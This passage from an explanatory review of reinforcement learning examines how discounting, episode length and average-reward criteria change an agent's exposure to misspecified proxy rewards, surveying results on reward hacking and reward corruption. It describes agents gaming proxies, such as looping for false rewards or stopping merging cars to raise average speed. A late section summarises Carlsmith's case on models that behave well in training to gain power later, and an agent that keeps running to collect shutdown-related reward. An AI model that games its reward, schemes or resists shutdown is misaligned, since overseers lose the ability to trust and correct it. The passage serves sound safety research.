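Most agents don't maximise this average. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted sum for each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They ignore the effect of that choice on how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the discount factor changes the problem itself for such algorithms. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, also maximise the discounted sum from the agent's starting states.

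In the shortcut example, a policy's value depends heavily on the starting point. At γ = 0.99, always taking the shortcut is worth about 0.96 from the moment of choice, against 0 for refusing. Averaged over every state in the cycle, the same policy is worth −0.998/0.01 = −99.8, because the average includes the states just before the harm. An agent that maximises its discounted sum from the moment of choice takes the shortcut. Its discount factor does affect its behaviour, so it can also affect how the agent responds to a reward error.

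The result is also less useful in environments with several closed regions, which an agent can't leave once it has entered. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its own components on a risky route. In such environments the fractions d(s) can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose one policy earns 3 per step in the first of two closed regions and 0 in the second, while another earns 1 per step in both. The first policy has the higher gain only if the agent starts in the first region. To rank the two policies, the designer again has to decide how much weight to give each starting point.

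### The case for average reward

Dewanto and Gallagher recommend average reward mainly for environments in which every policy keeps returning to every state. Each policy's gain is then the same from every starting state, so a policy with the highest gain is best wherever the agent begins. A learning algorithm needs only one estimate of the gain for all states, which may speed up learning.

The gain criterion also needs no discount factor, and a badly chosen one can steer training towards the wrong policy. Dewanto and Gallagher mapped the scores of policies with two adjustable parameters in three small environments. When the discount factor γ was too low, the policy with the highest gain was only a local maximum of the discounted sum, so an algorithm that found the global maximum would miss it.

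Critics of discounting also point out that researchers often train an agent on a discounted sum of rewards but report its undiscounted reward over test runs of a fixed length. This suggests that many researchers don't see the discounted sum as their real goal. Average reward is closer to what they report, especially if the agent settles into its long-run behaviour during the test.

For tasks that end, Dewanto and Gallagher add a state that sends the agent back to the start, because otherwise the gain (the average reward per step) would always be 0. In two test environments, an average-reward agent trained this way reached the same performance as an agent trained on total reward per episode, and did so faster. But the two criteria can rank policies differently. A policy that earns 10 in ten steps, including the step back to the start, has a higher gain than one that earns 15 in twenty, but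 a lower total per episode.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) saw a related change in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* when they turned episodic tasks into endless ones. In their walking tasks, a simulated robot that was about to fall lost 10 points, went back to the start and continued. Agents trained on the endless version earned more there than agents trained on separate episodes, by choosing higher-reward actions that caused more resets. Raising the penalty made resets rarer. Removing the end of the episode therefore made the agents' caution depend more on the size of the penalty, which the designer can also get wrong.

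### The gap between total and discounted return

In tasks that end, designers usually care about the total reward per episode, called the total return. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards, called the discounted return, can fail to maximise the total return. Its example has two states and a finish. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, and either action gives a reward of −1. In the second state, it can finish for a reward of −1 or go back to the first state for a reward of γ.

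Going straight to the finish gives the best total from the first state, −2. Going back and forth forever loses 1 − γ on every round trip, so its total is minus infinity. But its discounted return is −1, which is better than the −1 − γ for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the agent goes back and forth instead of finishing however close γ is to 1. That is true only because they set the reward for going back equal to γ, so the reward changes whenever γ does. If that reward is instead fixed at 0.9, the agent goes back and forth at any γ below about 0.966 and finishes at higher values. Raising γ therefore fixes this example when the reward function is held fixed, but the designer would need to know how high to set it.

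Their general result is a bound on how much total return an agent can lose by learning from discounted return. Two of its three terms go to 0 as the agent's value estimates become accurate. The remaining term is

2L × √ξ × (1 − γ) × M,

where L is the maximum episode length, M is a limit on the size of the value estimates, and ξ measures how well the training data cover the situations that different policies lead to. If L, M and ξ stay fixed, this term shrinks as γ approaches 1. If an episode can go on forever, L is infinite and so is the bound. The bound then guarantees nothing, but that doesn't mean the actual loss is large.

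Yin and colleagues also show experimentally that discounting can make an agent sensitive to a reward it collects only once. In CartPole, a standard test task, an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. With γ = 0.99, balancing the pole forever has a discounted return of 100. When they gave the end of the episode a value of 100.1, one algorithm learned to let the pole fall within ten steps. With an end value of 0, the same algorithm kept the pole up for the full 500 steps. In an undiscounted total, the 100.1 points would not have made up for the roughly 490 lost by stopping so early.

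To compensate for discounting, Yin and colleagues changed the rewards in the training data so that episodes with higher total returns also had higher discounted returns. At γ = 0.97, this improved performance in every task they tried, including landing a simulated spacecraft and making a simulated robot walk. The new rewards no longer had their original meaning, and some changed sign. The agents did better with a proxy reward that differed from the true reward because the difference offset the effect of discounting.

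### Replies in defence of discounting

A discount factor is correct when it reflects a real chance that the process will stop. If that chance is 1 per cent per step, the process has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 steps, so 0.04 is the correct figure for the expected delayed harm. This defence works only if the harm can't happen once the process has stopped. If the harm will affect other people whether or not the agent is still running, the chance of a shutdown is no reason to discount it. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the agent's state or actions.

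Discounting also makes learning more stable. Many algorithms start with rough estimates of each state's value and repeatedly update them from one another. When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 rounds. There is no such guarantee without discounting, although some average-reward algorithms address this by measuring values relative to a reference state.

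Critics of discounting can accept that it helps algorithms learn without accepting that it should define the agent's goal. *Reward Centering* treats the average reward as the goal and γ as only a parameter of the algorithm. Its method subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward the agent receives. In the three-state loop at γ = 0.99, this changes the values from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between states stay the same, but they are much easier to learn because the agent no longer has to learn the 100 that all three values share. *Reward Centering* reports that the method also helped in larger tasks, although performance there still fell somewhat as γ approached 1.

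Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, compared discounted and average-reward algorithms that estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features. As γ approaches 1, the discounted estimates approach the average-reward ones, and with suitable scaling the two algorithms also behave similarly during learning. Some of the apparent advantage of average reward may therefore come from how researchers scale the discounted version.

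Average reward also requires more assumptions about the environment. The theory of discounting covers any finite environment, but many average-reward algorithms assume that the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run. Wan and colleagues designed their no-reset tests to meet this assumption. For example, they gave one simulated robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could recover after flipping over. Their example of a task that violates the assumption is Hopper, in which a simulated robot can't stand up after a fall. The assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, which are often the ones a designer most wants to prevent.

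Yu and Heidt have since developed average-reward algorithms that don't need this assumption. Their basic method divides a finite environment into regions in which the agent can move freely between states, and estimates the best average reward in each. It then calculates whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it. The method requires a list of the states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities.

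### Whether research on average reward considers wrong rewards

Most recent work on average reward is about learning algorithms and takes the reward function as given. Naik's dissertation on long-lived agents, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, describes the approach as under-studied. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) deals with problems in which the time between decisions varies. Yu and Heidt assume that observed rewards are correct on average, but they note that their division into regions doesn't depend on rewards, so it could remain useful when preferences change. A designer who corrects a faulty reward function could presumably keep the division too.

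Even research on robustness can leave out reward errors. In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, Roch, Atia and Wang (2026) train agents to perform well in the worst of many possible environments. These environments have different transition probabilities but the same reward function.

*Reward Centering* covers one simple error, a constant c added to every reward. In an endless task, this error doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted value and makes standard algorithms learn much worse. Subtracting the average reward removes the problem. In a task that ends, the same constant can change which policy is best, because a positive c rewards the agent for making the episode longer.

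Another approach is to derive the reward from a formal description of what the agent should do, such as a requirement that a robot keep returning to its charging station. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites Naik and colleagues' case for average reward and translates such descriptions into average-reward problems. This avoids mistakes in writing the reward function by hand, but the description can still be wrong.

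*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies wrong rewards under the average criterion. In its example, the true reward is 0 in a waiting state, −1 in an intermediate state and large, such as 100, at a goal. On each step in the waiting state, the agent has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of reaching the intermediate state. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

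Suppose the proxy reward is 5 in the intermediate state, because the designer wanted to encourage progress. Staying there forever averages 5 per step under the proxy, while going to the goal each time averages 1.03. An average-reward agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight tendency to reward the means as well as the end has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

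Marklund and colleagues show that the same error can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. People often choose something for what it will lead to, and the system may infer that they like the thing itself. They cite an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key it needed. They also suggest that if a designer wants an agent to shut down and the agent earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it might keep running to collect more of that reward.

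In the three-state example, a discounted agent avoids the mistake if its discount factor is low enough. With γ = 0.9, the proxy gives a discounted sum of 50 for staying in the intermediate state and about 102 for going to the goal each time, so the agent goes to the goal, as the designer wants. With γ = 0.99, the sums are 500 and about 203, so the agent stays. The average criterion makes the error more harmful here than a low discount factor does, because the proxy reward is too high in a state the agent can occupy indefinitely.

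## The view that the choice of criterion is secondary

Some researchers think a designer with a faulty reward function gains little by changing the horizon. In their view, the outcome depends mainly on how the proxy differs from the true reward, whether the agent gets any feedback that could expose the difference, and how strongly training optimises the proxy. They cite theorems that hold at almost any horizon and evidence that training often doesn't optimise the criterion the engineer wrote down.

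### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe however hard an agent optimises them. They call a pair of reward functions unhackable if the two never rank any policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as reversals, so a proxy can give the same score to policies that the true reward scores differently. Some pairs meet this definition for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same score, so it can't reverse any ranking. Two equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

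The example of a cleaning robot falls between these cases. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen and the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because a list with a higher proxy score never has a lower true score. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

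Even the better proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that has a 10 per cent chance of cleaning the attic and does nothing else scores 0.1 under both reward functions. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A stationary policy chooses its actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Over the set of all stationary policies, any unhackable pair of reward functions is either equivalent or includes a trivial one. The same is true if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

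The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of them differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into a reward function that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward function at that point is a proxy that ranks them equally without reversing the order of any pair. This exception is of little help in practice, because many training methods move through a continuous range of randomised policies.

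### Whether the theorem depends on the criterion

The proof assumes a discounted sum, but it relies mainly on a policy's score being linear in the occupancy measure, which is true of all three criteria. For example, if an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies and then sticks to its choice, its expected score under each criterion is the weighted average of the two policies' scores.

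If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose some other policy has the same proxy score as a random choice between these two that picks the best 30 per cent of the time, but the same true score as one that picks it 60 per cent of the time. A random choice that picks the best policy 45 per cent of the time would then beat this policy on the proxy and lose to it on the true reward, so the pair would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the reward functions equivalent. The argument does not depend on the length of the horizon.

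A stationary policy can't base its actions on an earlier coin toss, so the proof for stationary policies also needs the occupancy measure to vary smoothly with the policy. This condition holds for the discounted sum, for the long-run average if every policy keeps returning to every state, and for fixed-length episodes if the agent can see how many steps remain.

Under the long-run average, the theorem can fail when some choices are final. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where at each step it can stay, enter room A or enter room B, and it can never leave either room. The true reward per step is 2 in the hall, 1 in A and 0 in B. The proxy reward is 1 in the hall and 0 in both rooms. A stationary policy with any chance of leaving the hall will eventually leave, so its average proxy reward is 0 and its average true reward is at most 1. A policy that always stays in the hall averages a proxy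 reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards are not equivalent, because the proxy gives A and B the same reward, but they are unhackable, because the proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

With γ = 0.9, the same pair is hackable. An agent that stays in the hall with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise enters B, has a proxy score of 1.82 and a true score of 3.64. An agent that goes straight to A has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 11. So the criterion can determine whether a proxy is hackable, but only in special environments, and not even there if the agent can toss a coin at the start.

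A more serious limitation is that the theorem only classifies a proxy as hackable or not. A proxy that reverses the order of two nearly equal policies counts as hackable, and so does one that sends a boat round a lagoon forever. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than some amount ε of true reward. They also point out that training may never find the policies in question. A dishwashing robot's proxy may undervalue solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve it while learning to wash dishes. Someone who worries about long horizons can accept the theorem and still argue that a longer horizon makes the loss larger or easier for training to find.

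### Agents that know their reward may be wrong

Everitt and colleagues studied whether an agent could protect itself by allowing for errors in its reward. In their model, a corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. They measure performance by regret, which is the total true reward that the best policy for that environment would collect in a given number of steps, minus the total the agent collects. Like the episodic criterion, regret uses undiscounted totals over a fixed period.

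Under the no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 100, so an agent that earns 80 in one earns 20 in the other.

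Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can suspect that the shower reward is false, but it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

The same proof works for the other criteria. The two scores add up to 1/(1 − γ) under discounting and to 1 under the long-run average, and the factor of one half stays the same.

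Assuming that any error is possible is extreme, so Everitt and colleagues also tried a much easier setting. Only a few states have corrupted rewards, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Both an ordinary agent and a Bayesian agent that tries to work out the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. With ten states at risk, their long-run regret can reach 0.9 per step, where the largest possible reward is 1. In the environment that proves this, every state is one step away from every other, so an agent that had learned the observed rewards but looked only one step ahead would go to the same bad state.

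Better feedback does help an agent identify false rewards. An ordinary agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent also learns about the rewards of other states, for example from a person's careful evaluations. If at most q states give corrupted information, and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote recovers the true reward. With one corrupted state, checking from three states is enough. The agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

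This remedy suits a broken sensor, because the sensor's error depends on where the agent is when it takes a reading. It wouldn't have fixed the boat race if every evaluation had counted targets hit instead of progress in the race. Everitt and colleagues say that mistakes by human evaluators probably call for different assumptions.

A later result seems more encouraging. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider finite environments with episodes of fixed length, where an adversary can tamper with rewards and transitions. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret over T episodes is at most

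min(1/Δ, √T) + C,

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies and C is the total amount of corruption. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. Over 10,000 episodes √T is 100, and corruption totalling 50 raises the bound by only about 50. But if the reward function contains the same mistake in every episode, C grows in proportion to T. The loss per episode then need not shrink, however long the agent trains.

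### Stronger agents with the same proxy

An early set of experiments tested how the strength of optimisation affects reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies across four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of an epidemic in which the agent sets social-distancing rules, a simulator of a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and the Atari game Riverraid. They made agents stronger in four ways:

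- giving them larger neural networks
- training them for more steps
- letting them choose their actions more precisely
- giving them more accurate observations.

They relied mainly on network size and used the other three as checks. Optimisation lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those, the drop was sudden because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size.

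The clearest case involved cars merging onto a motorway, with average speed again used as a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

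In the epidemic model, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but would probably have been unpopular.

The proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated, even where hacking occurred, so checking the correlation in ordinary behaviour would have given a designer little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

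Making the agent stronger didn't always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards.

Pan and colleagues found that a tolerable proxy can become harmful when the agent gets stronger, even if its horizon stays the same. Because they didn't vary the discount factor, their experiments don't show how much difference a longer horizon would have made.

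### Horizons that algorithms can't use

An engineer can in principle make an agent more far-sighted by raising γ, but the learning algorithm may fail first. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained the simulated Hopper robot with TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and they judged each agent by its total undiscounted reward. They tried discount factors between 0.9 and 1, with five training runs for each.

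In theory, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 makes the best discounted policy also the best for total reward. In practice, TD3 did best at about γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. Agents were too short-sighted at lower values, while at higher values learning became unstable and performance fell, which Tessler and Mannor attribute to noise in the learning process.

In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at a much longer horizon in the dungeon game NetHack. They trained agents for 8 billion steps with PPO, another standard algorithm. Performance rose steadily as they increased γ to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values. They think the likely cause is that estimates of long-run reward became too variable. Even 2,000 steps is short for NetHack, since a successful human player typically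 takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns.

Matthews and colleagues also tested a two-level agent. A controller chooses how much weight to put on each of five reward functions, and a lower-level policy maximises the resulting mixture. Changing the controller's discount factor made little difference. Even with that factor close to 0.99, the agent outperformed PPO with a discount factor of 0.9995. But the lower-level policy always used a discount factor of 0.999, so the agent as a whole was never very short-sighted. They attribute its advantage to better exploration.

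Matthews and colleagues' choice of reward function also supports the view that the proxy matters more than the horizon. An agent can raise NetHack's in-game score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak enemies as they appear. The researchers therefore rewarded the agent for revealing new parts of the map. The map is finite, so the agent can keep earning this reward only by moving on through the dungeon.

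These results weaken a simple argument against long horizons. An engineer who sets γ to 0.9999 may get an agent that is worse at everything, including exploiting errors in the reward. But the horizon beyond which performance falls depends on the algorithm and the task, and better algorithms may extend it. Up to that point, the NetHack agents got better at collecting reward as their horizon grew.

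### A missing discount factor

Even when training is stable, many algorithms optimise something other than the discounted sum. To maximise the discounted sum, a policy-gradient method should change the policy's parameters in the direction

E[Σ γᵗ × ψ(sₜ, aₜ) × Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here ψ is the change in the parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and Q is the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. Discounting appears both inside Q, where it determines how much later rewards count in evaluating each action, and in the factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to decisions later in the episode.

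Many implementations leave out the factor γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 should have a weight of about 0.007, but without the factor its weight is 1. Suppose a boat reaches a lagoon full of wrongly rewarded targets at step 500. Under the stated objective, its choices there would barely affect the network it also uses for the rest of the race. In the usual implementation, they have the same weight as its choices at the starting line. The discounted occupancy measure therefore doesn't describe how much each reward error influences training.

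Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent makes two decisions and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. Let p₁ and p₂ be its chances of getting the first and second decisions right, each controlled by its own parameter. The update changes the first parameter in proportion to γp₂ and the second in proportion to p₁. If both changes followed the gradient of a single objective, p₂ would affect the first as strongly as p₁ affects the second. The ratio of these effects is γ to 1, so they are equal only without discounting.

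In another example of how badly this can turn out, a single parameter controls both of an agent's decisions, so the agent has the same probability of choosing action 1 each time.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first decision | 1 | −1 |
| Immediate reward for the second decision | −2 | 2 |
| Later reward that follows from the second decision | 100 | −100 |
| Total if the agent always chooses this action | 99 | −99 |

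With γ = 0, the discounted sum includes only the first reward, so action 1 is best. It is also best for the undiscounted total. The shortened update gives both decisions full weight and uses only their immediate rewards. The second decision's update towards action 2 is twice as large as the first decision's update towards action 1, so the agent learns to choose action 2 every time, which is the worst possible policy under both criteria.

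Nota and Thomas then examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in the popular software library stable-baselines, including PPO and TD3. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the original papers pointed this out. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise notes that researchers have often mistaken the shortened formula for the gradient of the discounted sum.

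In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem covers only the plain update. Complete algorithms add other features, such as reusing old data, and the theorem doesn't show what those algorithms optimise. Methods that omit the factor also work well in practice, for reasons that are still unclear. And γ still affects what the agent learns, because it remains in Q.

### Goals that reach beyond the training horizon

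A trained system may also pursue goals over a longer period than its training rewarded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training rewards a model only for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long. The model could still learn to pursue as many gold coins as possible over all time, since that goal may lead to the same behaviour during training.

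The incentivized episode can also be longer than what engineers call an episode. Carlsmith describes a test in which, each day, an agent can take a reward of 1 or give the next day's agent a reward of 10. If each day is a separate episode, an agent that cares only about the current episode should take the 1. In experiments that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020, simple policy-gradient agents took the 1, but some agents trained with Q-learning gave up their own reward almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore later episodes.

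If the horizon of a learned goal can differ from the training horizon, a low discount factor or a short episode doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. This also matters for Shah and Ngo's dispute over approval, because a model trained on approval of single actions could still learn a goal that depends on distant results.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the training horizon affects the risk. Neither five-minute nor month-long training episodes put direct pressure on a model to care about the next century. But a model that has practised reasoning about the distant effects of its actions may more easily acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. He calls part of this view a "very hazy" intuition, and he offers no experiment to test it.

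Short episodes carry a similar risk if developers use them to teach long-term goals. A company might reward a model today for actions that seem likely to increase profits next year. An evaluator who must guess at distant consequences may not be able to tell which long-term goal the model has learned. Developers already do something similar when they train a chatbot to be harmless. Each training conversation is short, but they want the chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

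The reply to the claim that training horizons don't matter is that incentives still shape what a model learns. A model that gives up reward within the episode for something later will score worse, so training will tend to change it. The exception is a model that deliberately scores well in training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards.

Carlsmith also argues that short-term incentives can be enough for long-term work. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, and asks an AI system for one step at a time. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, a system that optimises only for the reward for its next suggestion could still produce a successful plan. He considers this quite a bit safer than giving the system the long-term goal directly, but accepts that developers may not have enough control over what their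 systems learn to keep the goals short-term.

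## Which reward errors each criterion amplifies

A longer horizon can make an agent more sensitive to one reward error and less sensitive to another. The effect depends on how often the agent can collect the erroneous reward and how often it would have collected the reward it gives up. We can calculate this exactly in small examples. A general bound also limits the damage from small errors under all three criteria.

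### The worst case when every reward is slightly wrong

Suppose the proxy reward is always within ε of the true reward. A policy's score is the sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, which is why Karwowski and colleagues can treat the search for the best policy as a linear programming problem. So a policy's proxy score equals its true score, J, plus E, the sum of the reward errors weighted by the same occupancy measure.

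Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the proxy. Since π̂ has at least as high a proxy score as π*,

J(π̂) + E(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + E(π*),

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E(π̂) − E(π*).

The left side is the true score the designer loses by optimising the proxy. It can't be larger than the extra error that π̂ collects compared with π*.

In general, E lies between −ε and +ε times the total weight of all steps. That weight is 1/(1 − γ) for the discounted sum, T for an episode of T steps and 1 for the long-run average. The largest possible loss is therefore:

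- 2ε/(1 − γ) for the discounted sum
- 2εT for the total over T steps
- 2ε per step for the long-run average.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same factor of 2 differently. For any fixed policy, the true and proxy discounted sums differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Comparing the two policies uses this bound twice, because the proxy may undervalue π* and overvalue π̂. For the average criterion, *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly proves that if a policy's gain is the same from every starting state, a reward error of at most ε changes that gain by at most ε.

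The bounds for the discounted sum and the episode grow with the horizon, but so do the scores. The table gives the numbers for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01. Multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ expresses it per step.

| Criterion | Highest possible score | Largest possible loss | Largest possible loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
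| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The worst-case loss per step is 2ε under every criterion, and a choice between two endless paths can come arbitrarily close to this. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the true reward per step is 0.519 on one path and 0.5 on the other. If the proxy is 0.01 too low on the better path and 0.01 too high on the worse one, it assigns them 0.509 and 0.51. The agent then takes the worse path under any criterion and loses 0.019 per step.

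The factor 1/(1 − γ) is weak evidence that long horizons are dangerous, since most of it comes from measuring in larger units. The bound also doesn't give the smallest error that can change what the agent does, and it measures the loss by the agent's own criterion, which may not be the designer's.

### An error the agent can collect again and again

Suppose an agent can finish its task on the first step, collect a prize of B = 10 and earn nothing afterwards. It can instead enter a loop that is truly worth 0 on every step, but where the proxy reward is ε. The proxy is correct about the prize. (This example and the others in this section without a named source are invented, and their numbers come from arithmetic, not experiments.)

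Under the proxy reward, looping has a discounted return of ε/(1 − γ), so the agent loops when ε is greater than (1 − γ)B. Over an episode of T steps, looping has a total return of εT, so the agent loops when ε is greater than B/T. Under the long-run average, finishing has a gain of 0 and looping has a gain of ε, so the agent loops for any positive ε.

| Criterion | The agent loops if the error per step is above |
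|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.01 |
| Long-run average | 0 |

As people who worry about long horizons expect, raising γ lets a smaller recurring error outweigh the prize. At γ = 0.9, the error has to be a tenth of the prize on every step to match it, which a designer might well notice. At γ = 0.999, a thousandth is enough. The boat race had a recurring error like this.

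The inequality above is nearly tight for these numbers. At γ = 0.99 with an error of 0.11 per step, looping collects 0.11 × 100 = 11 in errors and finishing collects none, so the loss can't be more than 11. The actual loss is the prize of 10.

Under the average criterion, an error of 0.001 per step leads the agent to loop instead of finishing and give up a prize of 10, even though the bound limits the loss to 0.002 per step. The bound still holds because a one-off prize doesn't affect the gain, so finishing and looping both have a true gain of 0.

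When the reward function is correct (ε = 0), finishing and not finishing tie under the average criterion, so the agent has no reason to finish unless it breaks ties by comparing bias. Any positive ε removes the tie, and the agent then prefers not to finish. Because the average criterion ignores the prize for finishing, even a tiny error outweighs it.

The result changes if the prize also recurs. Suppose each attempt at the task takes 20 steps, gives a reward of 10 on the last step and then starts again. At γ = 0.9, the agent chooses the loop over the task if the error is above about 0.15 per step. The threshold rises to 0.45 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.5 under the long-run average. Longer horizons are now safer, because an agent with a shorter horizon discounts a prize 20 steps away more heavily. This supports the case for average reward in tasks that never end, where the rewards that matter often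 recur.

### An error the agent can collect only once

Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless paths. The better path gives a true reward of 1 per step and the worse path gives 0.9. The proxy is correct except for a false bonus of 5 on the first step of the worse path.

The proxy gives the worse path a one-time bonus of 5, but that path earns 0.1 less per step, so its discounted return exceeds the better path's by 5 − 0.1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the difference is 4, and the agent takes the worse path. At γ = 0.98 it is 0, and the agent is indifferent. At γ = 0.99 it is −5, and the agent takes the better path. If the agent instead maximizes total reward over an episode, it takes the worse path when the episode has fewer than 50 steps. If it maximizes long-run average reward, no bonus is large enough to make it take the worse path, because it collects the bonus only once.

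In this example, the shorter horizon is more dangerous. An agent with γ = 0 is the easiest to mislead, since any false bonus above 0.1 is enough. Myopic optimisation keeps an agent from adding up an error over many steps, but also from weighing a single wrong reward against later rewards. This is one reason Shah's proposal needs an overseer whose approval already accounts for the consequences.

The table below compares the two examples by the smallest error that leads the agent to the wrong choice.

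| Criterion | Error per step that makes looping beat a prize of 10 | One-off bonus that outweighs a true loss of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | above 1 | above 1 |
| γ = 0.99 | above 0.1 | above 10 |
| γ = 0.999 | above 0.01 | above 100 |
| 100 steps | above 0.1 | above 10 |
| 1,000 steps | above 0.01 | above 100 |
| Long-run average | above 0 | none is large enough |

Making the horizon ten times longer makes the agent ten times more sensitive to the persistent error and ten times less sensitive to the one-off error. This is because a persistent error changes a policy's gain, which the horizon multiplies, while a one-off error changes only the policy's bias.

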